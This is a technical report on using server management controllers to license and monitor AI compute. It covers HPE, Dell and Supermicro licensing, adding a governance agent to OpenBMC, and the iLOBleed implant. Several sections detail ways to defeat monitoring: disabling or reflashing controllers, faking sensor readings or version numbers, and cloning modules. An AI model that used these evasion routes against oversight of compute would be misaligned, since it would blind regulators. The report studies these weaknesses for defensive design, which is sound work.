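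A regulator could detect some of this tampering. A server with a disabled BMC would stop requesting licences, although the operator could claim the server was switched off. Electricity meters or an inspection could test that claim. Many servers can also record when someone opens the case, but this is little help if the operator controls the record. These measures might deter a covert adversary but not an overt one, and stopping overt adversaries is the main reason to require a power-on licence rather than only monitor servers.

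### Who signs the licences

Whoever controls the licensing service could shut down data centres by refusing renewals. A government might use this power in a trade dispute, or an intruder might use it for sabotage. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue licences to operators who should not have them.

Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two out of three. If all three had to sign, a thief would need three keys, but any one regulator could block every renewal. With two out of three, no regulator could issue or block a licence alone.

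Requiring only two of the three regulators to sign would also make outages matter less. Suppose each regulator's service is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. Operators would be unable to renew about 3% of the time if all three had to sign, but only about 0.03% of the time if two were enough. Allied governments might act together in a political dispute, however, so assuming independence is optimistic.

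Petrie would let chip manufacturers distribute licences but not decide who receives them, because the manufacturers have commercial interests in the outcome. In a BMC scheme, the server manufacturer could also use its signing key to release firmware that ignored the licence or accepted only the manufacturer's own signature. If the scheme required several signatures on each licence, it would therefore need to require them on firmware updates too. Petrie and Aarne propose this for their monitoring processor, which would accept an update only if enough of the designated parties had approved it.

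## Paid feature licences on HPE iLO and Dell iDRAC

HPE and Dell already sell licence keys that unlock extra functions already present in their BMC firmware. When ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, entered a key on an HPE server with iLO 6, settings for directory logins and stricter encryption became available. A regulator could copy much of this system for issuing and tracking licences. The system is weaker evidence that a BMC could withhold computing power, because nearly everything these keys unlock is a convenience for administrators.

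### What each licence unlocks

HPE's current controller, iLO 7, comes in most of its Gen12 servers. HPE has discontinued several intermediate licences, leaving a free Standard level and a paid Advanced one. Dell's *OpenManage Portfolio Software Licensing Guide* (2026) describes three levels for iDRAC 10, the controller in its 17th-generation servers:

| Licence | Price with a new server | Main functions |
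|---|---|---|
| HPE iLO Standard | Included | Health monitoring, remote power button, firmware updates, text console before the operating system loads |
| HPE iLO Advanced | Paid | Full remote console, virtual disks, directory logins |
| Dell iDRAC 10 Core | Included | Hardware inventory, alerts, basic monitoring, firmware updates |
| Dell iDRAC 10 Enterprise | $1,394 | Core functions plus remote console, virtual disks, multi-factor login, power and thermal control |
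| Dell iDRAC 10 Datacenter | $1,785 | Enterprise functions plus telemetry, GPU sensor monitoring, advanced power management |

4networks' *HPE 512485-B21*, a reseller's product page, gives a recommended price of £310 for iLO Advanced on one server, with a year's support.

Neither company appears to charge for turning a server on. HPE includes the remote power button in iLO Standard, and Dell included remote power control in the lowest level of iDRAC 9, its previous controller. HPE does require an iLO Advanced licence for Core Boosting, which increases computing speed on some servers with Intel processors by keeping more cores at high frequencies. Without the licence, these servers still run but don't get the boost.

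### Telemetry as a paid option

Telemetry is the paid function most useful to a governance agent. Dell requires a Datacenter licence for telemetry on 14th-generation and newer servers, whether the controller streams the reports or another program collects them. On iDRAC 10, GPU telemetry and readings from individual GPU sensors also require this licence.

This may not matter much for new AI servers, because the Datacenter licence is the default on Dell's XE line, which includes its eight-GPU models. On other servers, a monitoring scheme would depend on an optional purchase. At list price, adding the licence to a server with iDRAC 9 costs $1,464, or about $1.5 million for 1,000 servers.

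A regulator could avoid some of this cost by polling (requesting readings one at a time), because even the lowest level of iDRAC 9 provides current power and temperature. However, Dell's *Transform Datacenter Analytics with iDRAC9 Telemetry Streaming* warns that polling a large data centre takes an enormous number of commands. A verifier who polled only server power would also lack most of the signals that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used.

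An agent built into Dell's firmware could presumably read the sensors without a customer licence, if Dell allowed it, but a program elsewhere on the management network would need one. A regulator could require manufacturers to enable telemetry on every AI server, which would probably be simpler than checking which customers had paid for it.

### How a customer installs a key

On an HPE server, an administrator enters the licence key in the controller's web interface or sends it over Redfish. HPE's developer page *iLO License service* explains that iLO holds one licence at a time, so a new key replaces the old one. A delete request removes the installed licence.

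HPE's terms tie each licence to one server for that server's life. But a customer who buys several licences can receive a single activation key for all of them. HPE cannot tell from such a key alone which servers the customer has paid to license, so it presumably relies on its sales records and the customer's honesty.

Dell's procedure identifies the server more directly:

1. The customer buys a licence, which appears in an online Dell account.
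2. The customer binds it to a service tag, the identifier that Dell gives each server.
3. Dell's website provides a licence file for that server.
4. An administrator imports the file into the controller, which rejects it if it is for a different generation of server.

As with the power-on licence, the controller does not need its own internet connection, because an administrator can download the file elsewhere and transfer it to the controller.

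Both companies also have tools for managing licences across large fleets. HPE's OneView management program lets administrators pool licences and assign them to servers. Dell's equivalent, OpenManage Enterprise, can download, bind, install and back up licences for many controllers. A regulator's licensing service would need similar tools, so the manufacturers' experience would be useful.

### Expiry and motherboard replacement

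HPE's paid licences do not expire. The one-year and three-year versions differ only in how long HPE provides support. HPE also offers a 90-day trial of iLO Advanced.

Dell's Enterprise and Datacenter trial licences last 30 days, and an administrator can import a trial licence only once per product. The controller therefore needs a record of any earlier trial, just as a power-on agent would need a record of the grace period it had used.

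Dell also sells a one- or three-year subscription that resembles a regulator's renewable licence. It covers the management of an entire rack, including turning its equipment on and off in a set order. Administrators install a licence on each server's controller, but OpenManage Enterprise enforces licensing across the rack and treats the whole rack as unlicensed if any server lacks a valid licence.

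OpenManage Enterprise warns the customer three months before a subscription expires, one month before, and on the day. It then disables the functions the subscription enabled. Dell's sales staff may grant a free extension on request. The warnings would suit a power-on licence well, but the regulator would need strict rules for extensions, since an operator could otherwise keep asking for more time to finish a training run.

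Secure Enterprise Key Manager, a separately licensed function that comes with Dell's Enterprise and Datacenter bundles, supplies the keys for self-encrypting drives. If its licence expires and no full licence replaces it, the customer loses access to the data on those drives, which is the most serious consequence of expiry in Dell's guide.

Replacing a server's motherboard normally replaces its BMC too. Dell lists a function called Easy Restore for this situation on iDRAC 9, and HPE's iLO 7 user guide (2025) includes a procedure for restoring the controller's configuration after a board replacement. It is unclear whether a paid licence always returns with the other settings.

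A regulator would have to decide whether to tie a power-on licence to a label, such as the service tag, or to a private key inside the controller. Technicians could easily transfer a licence tied to a label, but an operator might copy the label to a second server. A private key would be much harder to copy, but every repair that replaced the controller would require a new licence. The regulator would also have to cancel the old controller's registration, or the operator could repair the old board and run two servers with permission for only one.

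### A common format in Redfish

Redfish has included a standard way to describe licences since its 2021.3 release. To install one, a management program gives the controller the address of a licence file. The program can also list the devices that the licence should cover, which for a governance licence could be individual GPUs. A program that manages several controllers can install the same licence on selected ones.

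The controller then publishes a record of the licence. OpenBMC's source code includes the same definition, with fields for an identifying code and an expiry date. A verifier could read these fields in the same way on any server that followed the standard.

Only part of the format is standard, however, because the licence file contains data in the manufacturer's own format. One manufacturer's controller might not be able to check a file designed for another's. The expiry date in the Redfish record is only text reported by the BMC, so a regulator should rely on its own list of issued licences and use the Redfish record only for convenience.

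Manufacturers have adopted the standard unevenly. Lenovo's *Resource License* gives the standard Redfish address, but HPE uses its own address and record type. Lenovo also fixes the expiry-warning setting at zero days, so that field gives no advance warning.

HPE's format would be too small for the power-on licence described earlier. Its developer page shows a 25-character key, which could hold about 16 bytes if every character were a letter or digit. A typical digital signature alone takes 64 bytes, and the licence would also have to include the server's identity, the nonce and the expiry date. A licence file like Dell's would have enough room.

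### Supermicro's shared secret

Supermicro also charges for some management functions. It sells a 24-character key called SFT-OOB-LIC, which customers enter through the BMC's web page. Supermicro lists updates to the host's boot firmware among the functions the key unlocks.

fwupd's *Supermicro BMC License*, a page from an open-source firmware-update project, confirms that updating the boot firmware or BMC firmware over Redfish requires this key or a more comprehensive one. A regulator that wanted operators to install security fixes this way would have to make sure they had the licence.

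Kleissner (2018), in *Reverse Engineering*, showed that Supermicro boards made from 2013 to 2018 relied on one shared secret, so anyone who learned it could create valid keys for all of them. The signed power-on licence would avoid this weakness because the public key in each controller can check licences but not create them.

### What changes when the licence controls the GPUs

These products show that a manufacturer can issue licences, bind them to particular machines and manage them across large fleets. A power-on licence could use the same procedures, but it would be easier to bypass than a feature licence.

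A customer who wants HPE's remote console without paying has to get HPE's firmware to provide it. Disabling the BMC would not help, because that would disable the console too. An operator evading a power-on licence, however, needs only a running server, and disabling the BMC may be the easiest way to get one.

| What the licence unlocks | Where the lock is | Result of disabling the controller |
|---|---|---|
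| Remote console on iLO or iDRAC | The controller's firmware | The customer loses the console |
| Data on drives managed by Dell's key manager | The drives' encryption | The data stays locked once the drives need their keys again |
| Processor features sold through Intel On Demand | The processor | The features stay locked |
| The whole server, under a power-on licence | The controller's power signal | The server may run without a licence |

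Supermicro lets customers activate Intel On Demand through the BMC on one generation of boards. The BMC delivers the licence, but the locked features are in the processor. This is good evidence that a BMC could deliver licences to AI chips that do their own licence checks, as in Petrie's offline licensing proposal.

HPE calls iLO "key to making the server operational and boot", so its servers may be harder to run without a working controller than the older boards that have a jumper to disable it. But iLO might still be unable to enforce a licence against someone who had altered its firmware, as the attackers behind iLOBleed did.

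How much an operator would spend on an attack also depends on the value of the locked function. At $2 per GPU-hour, eight GPUs running all year would provide about $140,000 of computing, nearly 80 times the one-off price of a Datacenter licence. If a reliable bypass cost $1 million to develop, a customer would have to avoid buying 560 Datacenter licences to recover the money, but an operator with 1,000 eight-GPU servers would recover it in less than three days of forbidden use. For a state, the strategic value of the model could be much higher than the rental value of its GPUs.

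Manufacturers can also tolerate more evasion than a regulator can. If customers used the remote console on 5% of 100,000 servers without paying for it, the manufacturer would lose some revenue. If one operator ran that many AI servers without a licence, it would have 40,000 GPUs, which could perform 10²⁵ operations in about a week at the rate of useful computation assumed for the expired-licence example.

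Ordinary customers have other reasons to obey a licence. They need spare parts, repairs and firmware updates from the manufacturer, and a company caught using unpaid features could face a lawsuit. The same pressures would apply to a company evading domestic AI rules, and they might be strong enough to make a modest technical barrier worthwhile. These pressures would have less effect on a state that could obtain parts elsewhere.

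A stronger design would work more like the encrypted drives. The BMC could supply something the GPUs need to start, such as a key to decrypt part of their firmware, so that disabling the BMC would leave the GPUs unusable. But the GPU manufacturer would have to build or enable that lock, and it might as well then put the licence check in the GPU. Each GPU would also need its own key, and the key would have to change regularly. Otherwise, an operator could copy it once and supply it without the BMC.

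## Adding a governance agent to OpenBMC, with Cloudflare's GPU servers as the example

HPE and Dell control the firmware on their own BMCs. Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, uses OpenBMC instead and can change its own BMC firmware. Its work on GPU servers shows how engineers could add an agent to a BMC and how easily an operator could remove one.

### What Cloudflare changed

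In 2023, Cloudflare wanted to put GPUs into servers it already owned, for a service that runs AI models for its customers. *How we used OpenBMC to support AI inference on GPUs* (2023) explains that the servers had enough power for the GPUs but not enough cooling. Even with fans blowing directly at a fully loaded GPU, the engineers could not keep it below 95°C. Adding another fan lowered its temperature to 65°C.

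Running fans at full speed constantly wastes electricity and wears them out, so the engineers also tuned OpenBMC's fan program. The program sets the fan speed according to the gap between the actual and target temperatures, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. The engineers adjusted the weight of each factor in a text file until the GPU settled close to its target of 65°C.

The fan program needed the GPU's temperature, which the BMC was not yet reading. The engineers checked the manufacturer's circuit diagrams and found a slow data connection, SMBus, between the BMC and the GPU's slot. They used it to read a temperature sensor on the GPU card and a memory chip containing the card's serial number. A short configuration file gave OpenBMC the sensor's address, name and alarm temperatures. Administrators could then read the temperature and serial number over IPMI, without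 any software on the host.

These two readings would let an agent count the GPUs and notice when one was hot, but they would not be enough for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which needs nine signals.

Cloudflare could make these changes quickly because it no longer depended on the manufacturer's firmware. In 2019, all its servers used closed firmware from AMI. Requests for bug fixes or new features went through the server vendor to AMI and back, which could take months (Cloudflare, 2026). Security was another reason to switch. In *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities*, Chamorro and Weekly describe having to get a patch for serious BMC flaws from the manufacturer Quanta. They expected OpenBMC to make such fixes faster.

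Cloudflare still depended partly on its suppliers. Its engineers needed the manufacturer's diagrams and used the GPU vendor's software to check the temperature readings. Their early OpenBMC firmware also included a closed library from the server vendor, which they could not inspect or change. A verifier would have the same problem with any firmware that contained closed code.

Cloudflare's experience also suggests that adding an agent to older servers would take more work than a firmware update. The company hired its first OpenBMC engineer in 2020. By 2023, all new purchases of its 11th-generation servers came with OpenBMC installed at the factory, but Cloudflare had too few engineers to support many of its older models. It considers three developers the ideal minimum for the team and says people with OpenBMC experience are rare.

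Newer designs reduce this work. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023) presents a version of the plug-in control module that Petrie and Aarne suggested repurposing. Cloudflare designed it with Lenovo. One firmware image can support several server models by identifying the server and loading the matching hardware description. By 2026, Cloudflare had a single image for its 12th- and 13th-generation servers, and AI coding tools had cut the time to produce an image for an Arm server from weeks to days.

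### How a reading travels through OpenBMC

OpenBMC is a small Linux system made up of many services, which are background programs that each do one job. They share data over D-Bus, an internal message bus. According to OpenBMC's *dbus-sensors*, each type of sensor has its own service, so a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others.

NVIDIA engineers have written a service for GPUs. On a server with NVIDIA's GB200, a temperature reading would travel as follows:

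1. A program called Entity-Manager matches the server's hardware to configuration files and announces on D-Bus which components are present.
2. The GPU service finds the GPU's internal address and requests its temperature over MCTP.
3. The service publishes the answer on D-Bus.
4. Other services, such as fan control, receive the new value.
5. When an outside program sends a Redfish request, OpenBMC's web server, bmcweb, includes the value in its reply.

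OpenBMC's *nvidia-gpu* records a successful test of the temperature readings on a GB200 machine. Aghera's *nvidia-gpu* shows the Redfish reply for a GB200 power sensor, which reads 27.229 watts.

An agent would fit in at the fourth step, as another service that receives readings from D-Bus, so it would not need to contact the GPU itself. Oxide recommends this arrangement for its own servers, with one program reading each sensor and all others getting the value from it, so that they cannot end up with conflicting readings.

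As on Summit, OpenBMC reports a reading only when it changes, so the agent would have to save the latest value of every signal once a second. It would also need to check the status field that marks a sensor as faulty. At the end of each window, it could calculate the features, run the classifier and sign the result.

Developers would probably need to extend the GPU service first, perhaps by adding utilisation, memory use and PCIe traffic. OpenBMC's change history shows that the service publishes energy, power, temperature and voltage. It also reports a boost clock speed, but as part of the inventory, so this is probably the GPU's rated maximum and not its current speed. Google's *Integrate gpu-telemetry into build of nsmd* describes a similar telemetry service with a simulated device for testing, which could let developers do some of the work without a GPU server.

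A value on D-Bus may not come from a real measurement. OpenBMC's ExternalSensor type, for example, takes its values from an outside source. An operator could alter the GPU service to publish false readings, and the agent would have no way to recognise them. Changing a configuration file might be enough. Cloudflare's file identifies the GPU's temperature sensor by a bus number and an address, so an operator could change these to report a cooler component's temperature as the GPU's. The verifier would need to protect the configuration as well as the program code.

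### Whether the agent would fit

The Project Argus module, which uses the AST2600 chip, shows roughly how much space a recent BMC has. *Project Argus DC-SCM 2.0* (Nguyen, Chang and colleagues, 2023) specifies 1 GB of memory and 128 MB of flash storage. A governance agent would have to share the flash with the rest of the controller's firmware.

Reading nine signals from each of eight GPUs once a second produces 72 readings a second. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has 400 decision trees. Assuming each tree is about 20 levels deep, classifying one window takes about 8,000 comparisons per GPU. In their tests, a new window began every 15 seconds, so eight GPUs would require about 4,300 comparisons a second.

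For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari recommend two forests, one to recognise AI workloads and another to separate training from inference. That would double the computation, but even if each comparison took 100 processor instructions, the total would be under a million instructions a second, a tiny fraction of what one Cortex-A7 core can do.

Storing the trees could be harder. Rahman and Tajdari do not give the size of their model, but their settings limit how large it could be. They used 26,496 windows and required at least two in each leaf (the end point of a branch), so a tree could have at most 13,248 leaves and 26,495 nodes in total. At 16 bytes per node, 400 trees of that size would take about 170 MB, more than the module's entire flash.

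The real trees are probably much smaller, because a tree stops branching once it has separated training from other work, and most windows were easy to separate. With 500 leaves per tree, the forest would need about 6 MB.

XGBoost, which Rahman and Tajdari also tested, would avoid the problem. It builds trees one after another so that each corrects earlier errors. Their version, with 500 trees of at most six levels of decisions, was 98.14% accurate, compared with 98.21% for the forest. At the same 16 bytes per node, it would need at most about 1 MB. However, their main results on disguised training come from the forest, so a developer would have to check that the smaller model detects disguised training equally well.

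| Item | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for one forest | 4,300 a second | 20 levels per tree and a new window every 15 seconds |
| Largest possible forest | 170 MB | 16 bytes per node |
| Forest with 500 leaves per tree | 6 MB | 16 bytes per node |
| XGBoost model | Up to 1 MB | 16 bytes per node |
| Storing every reading | 50 MB a day | 8 bytes per reading |
| Storing only the results | 46 KB a day | 1 byte per GPU per window |

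At 50 MB a day, raw readings would fill the whole 128 MB of flash in under three days, and constant writing would wear it out. If the network failed, the agent could hold a few days of readings in memory, but would lose them if the server lost power. The results alone would fit in flash for months.

The agent would share a processor with fan control. Developers could protect fan control by limiting the agent's memory and processor time with systemd, the program that starts and supervises OpenBMC's services.

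### Who can sign the firmware

Engineers build OpenBMC with Yocto, a set of tools for assembling small Linux systems. To include an agent, a developer would write a recipe, a file with instructions for fetching and compiling the program, and add the agent to the image's software list. Another file would make systemd start the agent whenever the controller starts. The build command would then produce a single firmware image containing the agent. Cloudflare already builds its own OpenBMC firmware for particular server models, so adding one more service should be routine.

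The builder also decides how to sign the image. *Add image signing framework and open keys* (James, 2018) introduced OpenBMC's signing system. The build signs the image with a private key and includes the matching public key in the firmware, so that the controller can check future updates. If the builder does not supply a private key, the build uses a default one from OpenBMC's public source code, so anyone could sign an update that the controller would accept. James warned that the default key was not secure, and OpenBMC's developers discussed in 2020 whether to stop signing images by default. Yu later tested a build option that leaves the image unsigned so that a separate tool can sign it, which helps companies that keep their private key in a dedicated security device.

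Someone could bypass the update check by writing directly to the flash chip and replacing both the firmware and the public key. According to the documentation for U-Boot, the program that loads OpenBMC's Linux system, signature checks are worthless if an attacker can change the public key. In 2018, OpenBMC's developers proposed that U-Boot also check the firmware before it starts. But U-Boot is usually stored in flash too, so a better-protected component that runs earlier has to check it.

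On the Argus module, a separate root-of-trust chip, ASPEED's AST1060, checks its own firmware and then holds the BMC in reset while it checks the BMC's firmware. If the signature is wrong, the chip tries a fallback copy. If that fails too, the BMC does not start. The manufacturer programs the public keys into write-once memory, so nobody can replace them later.

The holder of the matching private key therefore controls whether the firmware includes an agent. Nguyen and colleagues describe this key as a manufacturer's key but don't say whether Lenovo or Cloudflare holds it for Cloudflare's servers. But large operators can put their own keys into hardware. On servers with Ampere processors, Cloudflare stored a hash of its own signing key in the processor's fuses to check the host's boot firmware.

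NVIDIA appears to keep more control over its own servers. The DGX H100 has a root-of-trust chip for its BMC, and NVIDIA tells customers to install packages labelled "prod-signed". If the BMC accepts only those packages, neither a customer nor a regulator could add or remove an agent without NVIDIA's cooperation.

### Keeping the agent installed

An operator under inspection who can modify the firmware, as Cloudflare did to add a temperature sensor, could also build it without the agent, or leave the agent running and alter the readings it receives.

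One solution would be to require a second signature from the verifier, much as Petrie and Aarne propose for updates to their monitoring processor. Because OpenBMC is open source, the verifier could build the firmware from the same source code and confirm that the result matched the operator's image before signing that image. Any closed-source libraries would have to be inspected separately or removed.

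The AST1060 might need new firmware to require two signatures, since Nguyen and colleagues describe a check for only one. A second signature would also slow updates. Cloudflare stopped using AMI's firmware partly because every change had to pass through two other companies. If a verifier took weeks to approve an urgent security fix, the monitoring scheme would leave the operator's servers exposed. The scheme could let the operator change fan settings without approval, but not the settings that identify sensors.

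The verifier could instead let the operator install any firmware and use signed measurements to detect a missing agent. This would preserve most of the operator's freedom, and the verifier could approve urgent fixes afterwards. But it would only detect the agent's removal, not prevent it, so it could not protect a power-on licence from an overt adversary.

### Three requirements for reliable readings

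Rahman and Tajdari list three things a monitoring system needs besides a classifier. The agent must get its readings from a source the operator cannot alter. It must sign its reports with a hardware-protected key, so that nobody can substitute another report on the way to the verifier. The monitoring software must pass a check that it is genuine before it starts.

How well current BMCs meet these requirements depends on who might cheat:

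| Requirement | If the tenant might cheat | If the operator might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that cannot be altered | Met where the BMC reads the GPU directly and the host cannot change the BMC's memory | Not met on a BMC with firmware the operator controls; not established for others |
| Signed channel to the verifier | An ordinary encrypted connection may be enough | Not established for any current BMC |
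| Verified startup | Specified for the Argus module; probably available on the DGX H100 | Useful only if the operator cannot sign firmware alone |

The first requirement is the hardest to meet, because the power readings in OpenBMC's examples have no cryptographic signature. Keeping the operator from replacing the firmware would solve most of this problem. Readings signed by the GPU would be better, because the BMC could pass them on but not alter them.

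A tenant could also interfere with the agent on older controllers. Chamorro and Weekly describe flaws in ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips that let software on the host read and write any part of the BMC's memory. On an unpatched server, a tenant with full control of the host could change the agent's readings or copy its signing key. Cloudflare patched its affected servers, and a cloud company would have to do the same before relying on an agent.

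An encrypted web connection for the signed channel would protect reports from outsiders but not from the operator. Chamorro and Weekly list managing its own security certificates among the benefits Cloudflare expected from OpenBMC. The same ability would let a dishonest operator issue a certificate to an ordinary computer that imitated a BMC. To prevent this, the agent's key would have to stay inside a chip that does not reveal it. The Argus module includes a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect keys, but Nguyen and colleagues connect it to the host, not the BMC.

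Verified startup is the most widely available of the three, although researchers have bypassed it on some Supermicro boards. The check confirms who signed the firmware, but not that the firmware contains an agent. Rahman and Tajdari also want it to cover the classifier and the code that calculates its features. If the verifier sent a new classifier after startup, perhaps to keep it out of the published firmware, the agent would need to check a separate signature before using it.

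### Three places to run the agent

An agent could run on the BMC itself, on a collector, or on a separate device that belongs to the verifier. A collector is a computer elsewhere on the management network that requests readings from many BMCs. NVIDIA's DPS program already gathers power and performance data from DGX servers this way.

| | On the BMC | On a collector | On a verifier-owned device |
|---|---|---|---|
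| New hardware | None | One or more computers per data centre | A device for each server or group of servers |
| Permission needed | From whoever signs the BMC's firmware | From the operator, for network access | From the operator, for installation and inspections |
| Available readings | Everything on D-Bus | Only what the BMC publishes over Redfish or IPMI | Its own measurements, if it has sensors |
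| Computing power | Limited | Ample | Depends on the design |
| How an operator could defeat it | Install other firmware | Send false readings from the BMC or an imitation | Tamper with the device or its sensors |

A collector would be the simplest choice for a cloud company that wants to monitor its tenants. It needs no new firmware, works with several makes of server and has enough storage for a large classifier. It would receive 72,000 readings a second from 1,000 eight-GPU servers, far fewer than Summit's monitoring system handled. The company could also update the classifier without restarting any controllers. Oxide applies similar reasoning to its own servers. It prefers to run complex software on the host, which has more memory and better debugging tools, and leaves the management processor with tasks such as cooling.

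Running the agent on the BMC would be most useful if the operator could not replace the firmware. The agent could then sign readings before they reached the operator's network and, if it also enforced a licence, control the server's power. If the operator could replace the firmware freely, the agent would offer the verifier little more protection than a collector would.

A verifier-owned device could protect its key, clock and records from the operator, but it would also need to take its own measurements. If it only requested readings from the operator's BMC, the operator could send it the same false values it could send any other collector. A current probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used would avoid this, but would require extra equipment and site visits.

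The verifier could also supply the control module. Argus uses a standard connector, so in principle a technician could replace the operator's module with the verifier's in a compatible server. The server would be hard to run without the module, which stores the host's boot firmware. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that the motherboard cut standby power when no module is present. A server built this way should not start with its controller removed, unlike the older boards on which a jumper disables the BMC.

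An internal lock prevents anyone from removing the Argus module without opening the server, and an optional sensor can record that the case has been opened, even when the power is off. But Cloudflare and Lenovo have published the module's circuit diagrams and parts list, so an operator could build a replacement. The verifier would therefore need to check a secret key in the module, not just confirm that a working module is present. Argus is designed for single servers of the kind Cloudflare uses, and a large eight-GPU system might need a different module.

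Operators may have good reasons to refuse such a module. The module would give the verifier control over the server's power and boot firmware, with the same risks of political misuse and sabotage as a licensing service. Open-source firmware would let the operator inspect the code, and requiring both parties to sign updates would stop the verifier from changing it alone. A company might accept those terms from its own regulator, but a state would be much less likely to accept a control module from a rival. It might find it easier to accept a current probe, which can measure a server's activity but cannot turn the server off.

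## iLOBleed, an implant in HPE's server controller

An intruder can change a BMC's firmware without the operator knowing. In December 2021, the Tehran security firm Amnpardaz reported finding an implant in the iLO controllers of HPE servers in Iran. An implant is malicious code hidden in firmware so that it survives reinstallation of the operating system. The firm named this one iLOBleed and believed its report was the first of real-world malware in iLO firmware.

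The implant blocked firmware updates while showing administrators that the updates had succeeded, and it displayed a false version number. Either behaviour would mislead a verifier who relied on the controller's reports.

### What happened to the servers

According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, Amnpardaz had investigated several such incidents since 2020. The attackers disguised their code as one of iLO's firmware modules. IT World Canada reported that they also altered some of the original modules.

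By the time Amnpardaz found the implant, it was wiping the servers' disks at intervals the attackers had set. Reinstalling the operating system left the controller's flash memory untouched, so the implant could wipe the new installation too.

Amnpardaz found no way to disable iLO completely, so victims could not have protected themselves by switching it off. An always-on controller would make a power-on licence harder to bypass, but it also leaves every one of these servers with a controller that intruders can attack.

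Amnpardaz did not identify the attackers, but judged from the cost of the attack that they were an advanced persistent threat, a term for skilled, patient groups that often work for governments. It also thought they had made a mistake by wiping disks, which draws attention to an implant that is otherwise very hard to notice. An operator hiding a training run would have no reason to attract attention like this.

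Amnpardaz found the implant only in iLO 4, the controller in HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers. HPE (2022) told customers that iLO 2, iLO 3 and iLO 5 were not affected. But in *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's customer forum, someone who claimed to work for Amnpardaz wrote that "these attacks" had also affected fully patched servers from Gen7 to Gen10. Gen10 servers have iLO 5. Both statements could be true if the attackers tampered with newer controllers without leaving iLOBleed on them, but the poster gave no evidence.

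### How the attackers might have got in

Nobody has established how the attackers installed the implant. The wiping destroyed the evidence, according to TechTarget's *Threat actors target HPE iLO hardware with rootkit attack*. Amnpardaz identified two possible routes, either through iLO's network port or through the server's operating system if the attackers had full privileges there. Unplugging the management cable would not block the operating system route, which is also the one available to a tenant who rents an entire physical server.

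In its customer notice, HPE blamed a flaw called CVE-2017-12542, which let anyone who could reach the controller over the network bypass its login and run their own code. HPE (2017) scored it 9.8 out of 10 on version 3 of CVSS, the standard severity scale, and 10 on version 2. The company fixed it in iLO 4 firmware version 2.53 in August 2017, more than two years before the earliest known attacks.

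HPE has not been consistent about this. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the attackers had exploited flaws that HPE patched in 2018. HPE (2018) describes one flaw from that year that let someone with an administrator account run code on iLO 4 and iLO 5. *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (2021), a Black Hat presentation, classifies it as a way around the signature check on firmware updates.

*The iLOBleed Implant*, an analysis by the firmware-security company Eclypsium, includes a screenshot of an infected controller. According to the caption, it shows version 2.55 on a login page from version 2.30. If the controller was really running version 2.30, it had both flaws, so the screenshot fits either of HPE's explanations. It does not prove that the owner had failed to patch the server, because according to Amnpardaz, attackers could return a patched iLO 4 to an older, vulnerable version, and owners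 could not prevent this.

### Updates that only appeared to succeed

When an administrator tried to update an infected controller, the implant faked the update. The administrator saw the usual messages, the log recorded a successful update, and the web console showed the new version number, but the old firmware, including the implant, remained in place.

HPE told customers to install the update it had released in 2017, which would close the flaw on a clean server. On a server with the implant, the update would appear to install but change nothing, so an owner who followed the advice could wrongly believe the server was now safer.

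A verifier would have a similar problem if a regulator distributed a governance agent as a firmware update. Suppose an operator runs the update on 1,000 servers and sends the verifier 1,000 log entries recording success. On any server with an implant like iLOBleed, the log entry would be false and the agent would be missing.

The implant could hide the agent's absence from the verifier by sending reports in the expected format in its place. If the update file contained the agent's signing key, the implant could also sign those reports. iLOBleed apparently read the version number from each update it blocked, so a similar implant could presumably read a key. The key should therefore stay in protected hardware and never be included in the update.

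Like the verifier, an honest operator would want to know whether an update had actually installed the agent. A cloud company that used BMC agents to monitor its tenants, for example, could not establish this from the controller's own log.

### What the false version number would hide

The infected controller in the screenshot showed version 2.55, which would have satisfied a verifier who required at least 2.53, the version that fixed the 2017 flaw. Raising the minimum to 2.60, which also fixed the 2018 flaw in iLO 4, would not have helped for long. The operator would have tried to install 2.60, and the implant would then have displayed that number.

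Comparing several reports from the same controller would not have exposed the implant either. According to SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers*, the false number appeared in the web console and "other locations". An implant that controls the firmware could put the same number in replies over Redfish and IPMI. A verifier might count the three matching answers as three pieces of evidence, although all came from the same altered firmware.

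The implant's one visible flaw was that infected controllers showed HPE's old login page design beside the new version number. A person could notice this, but a program collecting version numbers over Redfish would never load the page. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* predicted that the attackers would correct the design soon after Amnpardaz published its findings.

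A verifier could look for subtler mistakes of this kind by testing functions that exist only in the new version. This would catch an implant that kept the old firmware and changed the version label, but not one that let the real update install and then altered the new firmware, because every new function would work.

Examining the firmware itself would be more reliable. An inspector could copy it from the controller and compare its hash with that of HPE's genuine version. But HPE did not let owners read iLO firmware in the normal way, so Amnpardaz had to use known security flaws to copy it. In January 2022, the firm released an open-source scanner that copied the firmware the same way. Critical Insight advised against running it, partly because it might violate the server's warranty.

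The scanner also obtained the firmware through the controller itself, so a more careful implant could have supplied a clean copy. An inspector could avoid this by opening the server and reading the flash chip directly. That would be slow, but checking a sample might be enough. If an intruder had altered 20 of 1,000 controllers, an inspector who read 50 at random would have nearly a two in three chance of finding at least one. An operator hiding a training run on the whole cluster would have to alter all 1,000, so reading any one chip would reveal the tampering.

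For regular checks on every server, the verifier would need signed measurements from a separate chip instead of a version number from the controller.

### What HPE's startup check would have prevented

iLO 4 had no check anchored in hardware to confirm that its firmware was genuine each time it started. Once attackers had got altered firmware into the flash memory, the controller would run it after every restart.

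HPE added such a check, which it calls the Silicon Root of Trust, in iLO 5. Gazet, Perigaud and Czarny (2021), in *HPE iLO 5 security*, list the five stages through which that controller starts:

1. Code built into the iLO chip
2. A small first program that loads the next stage
3. A second loading program
4. The controller's operating system
5. The programs that provide iLO's functions

Each stage verifies the next, and changing the flash memory cannot alter the first. iLOBleed added and altered modules in the stored firmware, so the firmware's signature would no longer have matched and the controller should have refused to run it. The check would probably have prevented the implant from surviving a controller restart, and so from returning after each attempt to recover the server.

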